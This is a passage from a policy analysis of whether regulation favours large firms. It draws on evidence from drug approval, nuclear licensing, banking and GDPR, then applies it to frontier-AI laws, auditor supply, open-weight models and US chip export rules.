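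*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) applied the British comparison to companies with different research budgets. Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest lost only a little productivity and apparently benefited overall, because weaker competition increased their sales by more than regulation cost them. Among studies of the four industries, this one comes closest to what critics of compute rules predict. It is not wholly independent of the others, though, since Thomas also worked on the 1978 study and, with Bartel, on the 1987 research on workplace rules.

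### Why the FDA approved large companies' drugs sooner

The FDA also approved large companies' drugs faster. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) studied 766 drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000, including drugs the FDA had not approved. It found no consistent evidence that lobbying or political influence explained the advantage. Between 30 and 55 per cent of it came from familiarity, since officials had dealt with the large companies many times and were less uncertain about their work. The FDA also moved faster on the first treatments for a disease, when patients were pressing for one. Familiarity and early entry together explained up to 70 per cent of the advantage.

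Familiarity with regulators could favor established AI developers even if everyone acts in good faith. A developer whose models officials have tested three times will probably wait less for its fourth test than a newcomer will for its first. But the advantage need not last. Carpenter and colleagues cite work by the economist Mary Olson, who found that the advantage at the FDA had disappeared in more recent years and that changing staff incentives could reduce it.

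The 1962 law did not keep small companies out of the drug industry permanently. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, report that thousands of small firms had entered over the previous two decades. The estimated cost of bringing a new drug to market rose from $138 million in the 1970s to at least $1.2 billion in the 2000s, but Danzon and Keuffel are unsure how much of that rise regulation caused. *No Contest*, a study of 428 approvals from the think tank FREOPP, concluded that start-ups with little or no revenue now do most new drug development.

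Start-ups manage this partly because they can share the work with other companies. Carpenter and colleagues explain that one company may discover a drug and license it to another for testing in return for payments along the way, and a third may sell it. Approval rules can therefore leave many start-ups in business while pushing them into partnerships with established companies. OpenAI made a similar deal with Microsoft for compute, and a developer that couldn't afford to wait for approval might make one too, which would help it survive but make it less of a threat to its partner.

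### What a fee waiver is worth

Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of FDA reviews, which let the agency hire more reviewers and work faster. Danzon and Keuffel judge that this benefited both patients and companies. The fee for an application with clinical data was $4,682,003 in the year to September 2026 (FDA, *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*) and is lower for the following year (Lachman Consultants, *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027*, 2026). The law allows waivers and reductions, and a small company can usually avoid the fee on its first application.

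This year's full FDA fee for medical-device makers is $636,732, but a small business pays $159,183, according to RAPS's *FDA Unveils FY 2027 User Fee Rates*. Lachman Consultants' *FDA Announces FY2027 MDUFA Fees* (2026) explains that the lower rate is for companies with gross receipts below $100 million, and that those below $30 million may pay nothing for their first application for premarket approval.

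These waivers are easy to copy but remove little of the burden. The drug fee is about 0.4 per cent of a $1.2 billion development cost. Roughly half of that cost is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, and much of the rest pays for trials and failed drugs. A start-up that can raise the money for trials can nearly always pay the fee too. An AI law that waived registration fees for small developers but still required expensive evidence from them would help them about as little.

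Making approval itself cheaper seems to do more for competition. In 2017 Congress lowered the barriers to generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* found that significantly more manufacturers then entered the market and prices fell. He estimates that cheaper copies discourage some innovation but that consumers gained more than they lost.

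### Nuclear power: fifteen years to a certificate

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must be satisfied that a reactor is safe before anyone builds it in the United States. A designer can have a standard design certified once, so that buyers don't have to defend it again. NuScale, a start-up that designs small reactors, is a useful example of what this process requires of a newcomer.

McGough (2014), an executive at the reactor developer NuScale, told Congress that the company had been in preliminary reviews with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since April 2008. He called the uncertain time and process of licensing one of the project's highest remaining risks. The Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* (2020) reports that the NRC accepted NuScale's 12,000-page application in March 2017 and finished its technical review in under 42 months.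 The design certification became final in January 2023, nearly 15 years after the preliminary reviews began.

NuScale, a start-up, won US approval for its small reactor design with backing from an established company and the government. Its majority investor was Fluor, a large engineering company, and the Department of Energy had put more than $400 million into small reactors since 2014. NuScale said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour developing the information for its application (World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*), though a careful designer would have done some of this engineering without a regulator.

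NuScale's reactor design was the seventh that the NRC had cleared (McDermott 2023). The other six came from General Electric, Westinghouse, Combustion Engineering and South Korea's state-controlled nuclear company, or from ventures they had joined. These established companies hardly prospered, although their dominance of the approvals looks like entrenchment. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 because of cost overruns on American plants that used its certified design. American utilities could buy gas turbines instead, so the companies with approved designs had few customers. NuScale's first planned plant was cancelled in November 2023, after the expected price of its electricity rose and too few local utilities signed up.

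The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut the rate for advanced reactors from roughly $320 to $150 by excluding most overheads. If a review took 250,000 hours, the cut would save about $42 million, or about 8 per cent of what NuScale spent on its application. As with medicines, the regulator's fees are a small part of the cost of meeting its requirements. The discount depends on the technology instead of the applicant's size, so established companies with advanced designs also get it.

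Regulation also explains only part of the rise in reactor costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes more than half of the increase at American plants between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and the study linked only about a third of that rise to safety rules.

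This division is probably too neat, because a rule that changes halfway through construction also creates a lot of supervision and rework. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, found much smaller cost increases in several other countries, and falling costs in South Korea. South Korea also built similar reactors repeatedly, so its experience doesn't isolate the effect of regulation either.

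### Banks below the line

A new American bank needs a charter and, in practice, federal deposit insurance before it opens. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act added many rules for existing banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also lengthened the period of closer supervision for new banks from three years to seven, and kept it there until 2016.

*Scale Matters* (Dahl, Meyer and Neely, 2016), a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, used a survey of small and medium-sized banks to compare compliance costs. Banks with less than $100 million in assets reported that compliance took 8.7 per cent of their running costs, excluding interest, compared with 2.9 per cent for banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. If running costs come to 3 per cent of assets, a $100 million bank would spend about $260,000 a year on compliance. A $5 billion bank would spend about $4.4 million,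 which is 17 times as much for 50 times the assets.

This differs from the finding by Trebbi and colleagues that, across the whole economy, the smallest firms spend a smaller share of their wage bills on compliance than the largest. The likely reason is that a tiny bank still has to check its customers for money laundering and file reports, while a tiny firm in another industry is often exempt. However, the survey figures come from bankers, who have a reason to exaggerate.

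In the United States, more than 100 new banks opened in a typical year before the 2008 financial crisis, and almost none did after 2010. Small banks blamed regulation. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2016) uses the past relationship between economic conditions and bank openings to estimate how many banks would have opened after the crisis under the old rules. It concludes that at least 75 per cent of the decline would have occurred even without the new rules, because of low interest rates and weak demand for banking. When rates are close to zero, a bank earns little from the gap between what it pays depositors and what it charges borrowers.

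Later events make low interest rates a less convincing explanation for why so few new banks opened. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate above 5 per cent in 2023, yet fewer than 20 new banks opened in any year through 2024. Either the rules mattered more than the model implied or something else had changed, such as the growth of online lenders that don't need a bank charter.

The evidence about size thresholds is stronger. Dodd-Frank caps the fee that a bank with at least $10 billion in assets can collect when a customer pays by debit card. The cap cut the average fee from about 44 cents to about 24. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also directly supervises banks above that threshold.

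*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) found that banks bunched just below the regulatory thresholds, and used the size of the bunching to estimate how much banks would pay to avoid the rules. The estimated cost was substantial but well below what banks claimed in surveys.

Frontier AI developers may be less likely than banks to stay just below a regulatory threshold, even if a rule costs them just as much, because a bank can hold its assets at $9.9 billion for years and remain a good business.

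### Websites drop their smaller suppliers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, sets rules for anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, but it doesn't require companies to get approval before they sell anything. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, so a small company can be fined more than its annual sales.

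Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Within a week, websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent for visitors in the EU, and they were more likely to drop small ones. Concentration among the suppliers, measured by adding up the squares of their market shares, rose by 17 per cent. Most of the rise came from suppliers owned by Google and Facebook.

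In online data, customers' choices favored larger suppliers. A website that might be liable for its suppliers' mistakes had a reason to keep well-known ones, even if a smaller supplier complied just as well. AI rules could have this effect without costing a small developer anything directly. A hospital or bank that may have to answer for the model it uses will probably feel safer with Google's than with an unknown company's.

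By the end of 2018 the changes had faded overall but persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. Websites may have panicked and cut too much, then restored what they needed. A study that began in January 2019 might therefore have missed the entrenchment that was clear in June 2018.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found larger effects on entry. Among 4.1 million apps tracked in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, about a third left after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so halving their number also prevents some successes. Using a model, the researchers estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run, not counting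 any gain in privacy.

The law applied to developers anywhere in the world who had European users, so there was no unaffected group of apps for comparison. Google also tightened its technical requirements for the store in 2018, which may explain some of the exits. Writing an app costs much less than training a frontier model, so the result is a better guide to what might happen to the many small companies that build products on AI models than to the few that train the largest ones.

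### Approval before sale

In medicines, banking and online data, small firms bore more of the burden or lost more ground, at least at first. Regulation usually affected which firms entered or introduced new products before it affected market shares. Where researchers separated regulation from other causes, it usually explained a minority of the change. It accounted for more than a third of the rise in drug costs, about a third of the rise in reactor containment costs and at most a quarter of the fall in new banks. These effects are still large, and any of them could push out a challenger that was barely viable.

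Drug and reactor rules were so demanding because companies needed permission in advance. AI developers in Europe and the United States must notify officials, test their models and publish plans, but so far they don't need permission to release a model. China comes closer to the stricter approach, since it requires public chatbots to register with its internet regulator before launch. American chip exports that need a licence also require permission in advance.

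The data law is therefore the closest precedent for current duties on developers, and its effect on concentration was mostly short-lived. If Congress adopts licensing for models, Thomas's findings on drug companies become much more relevant. The 1962 drug law also shows that a small procedural change can matter. Before it, an application succeeded unless the FDA objected in time. Afterwards the FDA had to approve each application, and average approval times rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967.

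American law compensates drug companies for regulatory delay, but AI developers would get no such compensation. A patent keeps competitors from copying a drug, and since 1984 the law has restored up to five years of patent life lost to testing and review. A drug also keeps roughly the same value after a two-year delay. But the best closed AI models reportedly lead open ones by four months, so a six-month delay could outlast that lead.

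## What AI rules cost and whom they exempt

The 1962 drug law required the same proof from every company. AI laws in Europe and the United States require much less before a release, and the American ones impose their heaviest duties only on companies above a financial threshold. How well this protects challengers depends on where lawmakers set the thresholds, whether the thresholds keep pace as training gets cheaper, and how quickly a company must comply after crossing one.

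### Where the lines are

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025), set the pattern for American AI rules. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anyone who trains such a model has a few light duties, which are to post a web page listing the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

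The developer has heavier duties if it and companies under common control together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a safety framework, assess its models for catastrophic risk and publish summaries of the results. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

New York and Illinois copied these tests. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Illinois's SB 315 sets thresholds close to those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It is also the first American law to require annual independent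 audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

| Rule | Model test | Company test | Main duties | Start | Developers covered now (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | August 2025 | More than a dozen |
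| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million revenue last year | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 | 5 to 10 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | As California, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs; incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | 5 to 10 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | As California, plus registration and, from 2028, an annual audit; incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | 5 to 10 |
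| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Report on each new model, incidents within 72 hours | Proposed | 10 or more |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Same | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Safety framework, annual audit, registration | Proposed | 5 to 10 |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Same | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Continuous outside assessment | Proposed | 5 to 7 |

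The last column is a rough count, because few companies publish their training compute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI very probably meet every American test. Several Chinese developers might meet some of them. Regulators are not much better informed, since they rely on figures that developers report themselves (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

The European rule can apply to smaller developers than the others, because it has no financial test and its compute threshold is a tenth of the American one. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, but it still has to notify the Commission and justify that claim.

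### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) confirms the top tier that commentators reported. Affiliates' revenue and spending count toward its thresholds, which average about $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in AI spending a year over the 36 months. The middle tier begins at an average of about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year, so it would cover a company with very few customers that spent heavily enough.

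Each tier adds to the duties of the tier below, much like the gradual phase-in that reduces a company's incentive to stop growing just short of a threshold. A challenger that reaches the top tier is already spending so much that the extra assessment probably wouldn't change its plans. The step to the middle tier, where audits and registration begin, matters more.

Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is accurate today for the two upper tiers but not quite for the lowest, which applies to any company that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever its income.

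The bill's prospects are uncertain. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte was hoping for a committee hearing in November. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, and Democrats will control both chambers after that.

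Rep. Lori Trahan's new version of the bill would change who benefits. The July version would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers would make one federal filing instead of three state ones, a saving that matters most to the smallest covered developer. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law, so developers might have to comply with both the federal law and the strictest state's law. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

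### Revenue tests and spending tests

Every law in the table starts from the compute used to train a single model. The American laws also consider the company's revenue or spending, and these two tests exempt different companies. Suppose three companies have each trained one model with slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Company | EU AI Act | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab: $2 billion of AI spending and $30 million of revenue in three years | Full duties | Light duties | Light duties |
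| Challenger: $1.5 billion of AI spending in three years, $600 million of revenue last year | Full duties | Full duties | Middle tier |
| Carmaker: $300 million of AI spending in three years, $50 billion of revenue a year | Full duties | Full duties | Light duties |

The state laws treat the carmaker as a leading AI developer because they count all its revenue, including revenue from cars. The FRONTIER Act corrects this by counting AI spending. Both approaches exempt the research lab, which helps competition, since a costly rule could stop a challenger that is still building its first product. The exemption is harder to defend on safety grounds, because the lab may have a model as dangerous as OpenAI's and fewer people to guard it.

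California's legislature acknowledged this trade-off in the law's findings. It wrote of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" but warned that such companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

New York moved in the same direction during negotiations. Its original act covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*), while the final version uses California's revenue test. A start-up that had spent $150 million on such compute and had no revenue would have faced the full duties under the original act but now faces only light ones. New York also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* (2026).

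Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that frontier regulation should depend mainly on a company's characteristics, such as its spending on AI research. They argued that much of the danger comes from a developer's activities as a whole, including its work with models it never releases, and that training compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Their approach would also exempt a small firm that trains a strong model cheaply.

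AI spending is harder to measure than compute because it depends on how accountants classify salaries and data centres. The FRONTIER Act makes these classifications matter less by counting spending whether a company treats it as an immediate expense or an investment, but officials would still have to decide which costs count as AI development. A test based only on the company would also exempt a small firm entirely, even if its model is dangerous. Combining compute and company tests, as the American laws do, seems better for competition than using either alone, because a challenger owes the expensive duties only if neither test exempts it.

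### What compliance costs

The official cost estimates are small and mostly concern AI products other than general-purpose models. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected a company to spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements for an average high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The estimate was for products such as recruitment software. Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models later in the negotiations.

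The closest American estimate comes from a rule that BIS proposed in 2024 to carry out President Biden's reporting order. BIS expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. If there were 15, each would spend about 330 hours, or two months of one person's time. The rule never took effect, and the estimate covered only reporting, which is much cheaper than testing a model or paying an auditor.

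Staff costs give a better idea of the total. At the $400,000 a year that Karpf reports for junior jobs at Anthropic, $2 million pays for five people and the $20 million duty in the earlier example pays for 50. Five people might manage the paperwork and an audit of whether the company follows its own framework, while 50 would make up a serious testing department, which the leading developers would want even without a law. The legal duties therefore probably cost closer to $2 million than $20 million, but no published accounts show the actual figure.

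The burden also depends on how large a company is when the rules start to apply to it. The table below uses the smallest budget or revenue at which each set of duties can begin. For the EU, it uses the cost of one 10²⁵ FLOP training run a year at the cloud prices Sastry and colleagues assumed in 2024.

| Company | Yearly amount | $2 million duty | $20 million duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over the EU line | $52 million training run | 3.8% | 38% |
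| Just over the state revenue line | $500 million revenue | 0.4% | 4% |
| Just over the FRONTIER Act's middle line | $333 million AI spending | 0.6% | 6% |
| Just over the FRONTIER Act's top line | $3.3 billion AI spending | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| A leader | $10 billion AI spending | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The EU figures exaggerate the burden, because a developer's final training run is only part of its budget. Even so, a company just over the European threshold could face a proportional burden many times larger than a company just over any American threshold, and its duties apply even if it has no income. If complying cost $2 million, none of the American shares looks large enough to keep a company out. If it cost $20 million, the 6 per cent share at the FRONTIER Act's middle threshold might discourage a company already struggling to raise money.

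Leading developers also have a head start that the percentages don't reflect. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law requires much of what they were already doing. They can meet its disclosure duty with the system cards, or technical reports, that they publish with new models. A newcomer has to write all of these documents, but the frameworks are public, so it can copy their structure and should spend less on its own framework than the first developers did on theirs.

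Government fees are minor. New York will divide the cost of administering its law among the large developers. If the office responsible spent $5 million a year and five developers split the cost equally, each would pay $1 million. The statute requires "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify whether they should be equal or based on revenue. This is worth clarifying because equal shares would burden the smallest developers most. The FRONTIER Act's fee would cover only the cost of running its register.

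Fines could be a larger expense. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a month's delay could cost $30 million. That is 9 per cent of a year's AI spending for a company at the middle line and less than 1 per cent for one at the top line.

Duties also tend to grow, so a cost that is trivial in 2027 may not be in 2030. When Illinois passed its bill, Transformer called it "not a particularly burdensome bill" but reported that advocates were already discussing accredited auditors, safety standards and mandatory outside testing of models.

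### How a fixed line drifts

A threshold fixed in FLOP covers more models every year. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would have passed 10²⁶. They also estimated that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, would cover about 14 to 16 models a year. One company may train several models, so the number of developers covered would rise more slowly.

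Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run grows tenfold in 20 months and a hundredfold in 40. Sacks claims that a 10²⁵ threshold is about a hundredth of the compute of today's leading models. If he is right, the leaders passed it around mid-2023, which roughly fits the release of GPT-4 that March. On the same trend, the 10²⁶ threshold in the state laws would be a hundredth of the leaders' compute by the summer of 2028.

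The dollar cost of a training run matters more than the ratio. If the price of compute falls by 30 per cent a year, a 10²⁶ FLOP run that cost about $520 million in 2024 will cost less than $100 million within five years. The compute test would then exempt hardly any serious developers, and the financial tests would decide nearly all exemptions. Inflation and growth also weaken the financial tests, but much more slowly.

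A company that uses better algorithms to match last year's leading model with a fifth of the compute may stay below the threshold, even though its model is as capable as one the law covers. Heim and Koessler see this as a reason to lower thresholds over time. They also see a reason to raise thresholds, because a growing number of less wealthy developers exceed them. They don't think either reason always outweighs the other. Lowering thresholds is clearly worse for competition than raising them, though, because it removes exemptions from companies that found ways to use less compute.

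Which models a law covers also depends on how it counts compute. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because later adjustments usually added about 1 per cent to its compute, and at most 14 per cent, in the cases they knew of in 2024. The American texts also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its outputs. Developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning than they did in 2024. A company that trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and keeps improving it could cross the American threshold without starting a new model.

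Procedures for updating the line differ:

- The Commission may amend the EU threshold, but the Act contains no formula for doing so. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it regularly.
- California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them.
- The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce officials raise the compute and financial thresholds but not lower them. They would have to review them at least every two years.

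The FRONTIER Act's one-way rule is the best of these for challengers, since officials can't use it to extend the law to smaller firms. But two years is a long time between reviews. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest training run will use 16 times as much compute at each review as at the last.

### The line in Anthropic's draft bill

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could suspend a model only through a federal judge in Washington, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The News International reports that the bill would bar every other agency from suspending a model and override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

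Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered four criticisms of the draft, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced on his blog, thezvi. The criticisms concerned state laws, the power to block models, the harm thresholds and whether Anthropic had learned enough from the summer's incidents. Cimino said the harm thresholds came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz replied that an attack like the one on Hugging Face would not have met the thresholds.

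Neither man was discussing compute, which Sacks made the main issue at the end of November. The 10²⁵ threshold he objects to matches the EU's and is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act and all three state laws. If Anthropic keeps the financial tests in its June framework ($500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending), a lower compute threshold would not bring in any start-up that meets neither test. It would bring in large companies that meet one of them and have trained a model between the two compute thresholds. That could include many established software companies if the research test counts all kinds of research, because they can easily afford a training run costing about $50 million. So Sacks's prediction that the bill would reach most of Silicon Valley is more plausible for its big companies than for its start-ups.

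Those big companies are potential challengers too. A software company with a billion-dollar research budget is better placed than most start-ups to reach the frontier, and a 10²⁵ threshold would impose duties on it while it was still far behind. Lawmakers could avoid this with little downside by using 10²⁶, as every other American text does, or by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far.

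Requiring a judge's approval for a suspension probably protects small developers most, because a sudden suspension hurts a company with one product more than it hurts Google. Mowshowitz wants the government to suspend first and argue afterwards, which would be safer if officials were right but could ruin a small company if they were wrong. The FRONTIER Act is closer to his view. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and a final order that lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed only on a fresh finding. The developer would get a fast hearing at which the government must justify the order.

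### Ninety days to find an auditor

The FRONTIER Act's timetable would favor incumbents. Companies that already qualify as large when the bill becomes law would have a year to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register, while companies that qualify later would have 90 days. Incumbents could therefore hire the best auditors first, and a challenger would have to find one quickly when those auditors already had clients.

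Nobody knows how many qualified auditors there will be, but an invented example shows how large developers could lengthen the queue by retaining more of them. Suppose 100 people in the country can do the work, and six very large developers each keep a team of 12 for continuous assessment. That leaves 28 people. If an ordinary audit takes eight people three months, they can finish 14 a year. If each of the six developers keeps 16 people instead, only four are left, and they can finish two a year. Delays might grow before the price of an audit changed much, especially if auditors prefer long contracts with rich clients.

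Several of the bill's provisions would limit the supply of assessors. Organisations that assess very large developers would need a licence, which they could get only by showing independence from the AI industry, where most people with the right skills work. They could lose the licence if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had warned the developer and it had failed to act. Officials could also order extra assessments after an incident, taking assessors away from other work at short notice.

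Other provisions would increase the supply of assessors and auditors. Assessors may subcontract specialised tasks and would have broad immunity from lawsuits. Auditors for the middle tier need no licence, but they must demonstrate competence and have no financial interest in the developer. The continuous assessment duty wouldn't begin until a year after Commerce had licensed an organisation with capacity to take a client. But one organisation with room for one client would be enough to start that year for all six developers, which weakens the safeguard.

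Amuse on X proposes that assessors publish their waiting times and that developers be allowed to carry valid evidence from one assessor to another, so that switching doesn't mean repeating a year's work. A simpler remedy would be to suspend the deadline and the fines for any developer that can show it has asked every qualified auditor and none is available.

In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, a late audit would not stop a company from releasing a model. The audit checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, so the immediate risk from a shortage of auditors would be fines. Customers might still avoid a developer without a finished audit, much as websites dropped smaller suppliers under Europe's data law. Illinois has left time for an auditing market to develop, since its audits don't begin until 1 January 2028, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes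 AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

A shortage would cost small developers far more if they needed approval before release. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models and has said outside audits alone are not enough.

### Open weights and modified models

None of these laws forbids a developer to publish a model's weights. The EU exempts open-weight models from some of its paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. In California and New York, a large developer must produce the same framework and reports whether its model is open or closed. Those states' security duties apply only to unreleased weights, so they don't prevent a developer from deliberately releasing them.

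The FRONTIER Act is more demanding. It treats the release of a model's weights as a "substantial modification" when the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the developer must then publish a new report. For a company outside the top tier, this is still a disclosure duty. A very large developer such as Meta would also need its outside assessor to find that the benefits of its models outweighed their catastrophic risks. An assessor might well hesitate to make that finding for a model that nobody could withdraw, so Howard's fear of a gatekeeper is most realistic at the top tier, where it would affect incumbents rather than start-ups.

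Start-ups that adapt someone else's open model face a different risk, because a badly drafted compute test could count the original training run against them. SB 53 includes that run in a model's total, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. A start-up that spends $100,000 adapting a 10²⁶ FLOP model should therefore be exempt. Its status is less certain under the FRONTIER Act, whose definition doesn't mention the developer's own use. At worst, the start-up would face the light duties of the lowest tier, because its spending would be far below $1 billion. Congress could remove the doubt with one clause.

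New York's original act would have directly covered certain cheap imitations with capabilities similar to a frontier model's if their compute cost more than $5 million. The final act dropped that test, so followers that use distillation gained an exemption from state safety law while Anthropic was asking the federal government to act against industrial-scale distillation.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $17 million at the 2024 prices. Most start-ups that adapt open models spend far less. A well-funded challenger that built on an open model to try to reach the frontier could exceed the threshold, and would then have the same systemic-risk duties as the company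 that trained the original.

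## Whether chip export rules favoured the large US cloud companies

AI laws burden a developer once it has trained a large model, but export controls act earlier, because a company that can't get chips can't train a model or rent out compute. Critics who say Washington uses these controls to protect the largest American cloud companies usually point to the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. It would have let approved companies build data centres across most of the world while other companies in the same countries competed for a limited quota of chips. The government dropped it before anyone had to comply, so the argument is about what the framework would have done and how much of it survives in later rules.

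### Three groups of countries

Before 2025 the United States required a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The framework extended that requirement to the whole world and then granted exemptions that depended on the buyer's country. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe three groups:

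- **Allied countries** were the United States and 18 close partners, among them Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Companies based in this group could bring chips into any country within it.
- **Embargoed countries** were about two dozen states under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, plus Macau. Exports to them remained effectively banned.
- **The middle group** was everyone else, from Singapore and India to Yemen.

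A company belonged to the country of its ultimate parent. Volvo counted as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it.

Officials set quantities using total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. Nvidia advertises 1,978.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, so its TPP is 1,978.9 × 8, or about 15,831. Patel and colleagues note that no H100 gets within 25 per cent of the advertised speed, so buyers would have used up their allowances on performance they never received.

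A company in a middle-group country could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,699 H100 equivalents, without a licence, as long as BIS received notice. This loosened the rules for many buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia, who had previously needed a licence for any quantity. Larger orders counted against a national quota of 49,901 H100 equivalents for 2025 through 2027. A government that signed a technology security agreement with Washington could double its country's quota.

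The other route was to become a "validated end user", a company that officials had vetted in advance. National status covered one country and let the holder build up in stages to about 320,000 H100 equivalents there. Companies from allied or middle-group countries could apply, but they needed separate approval for each country and probably an agreement between the two governments. A middle-group company needed national status even to install many chips in an allied country.

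Universal status covered most of the world with a single approval. Only companies from allied countries could apply, and they had to spread their chips according to fixed limits:

- at least 75 per cent of their controlled compute had to be in allied countries;
- no more than 7 per cent could be in any one middle-group country;
- an American company also had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States.

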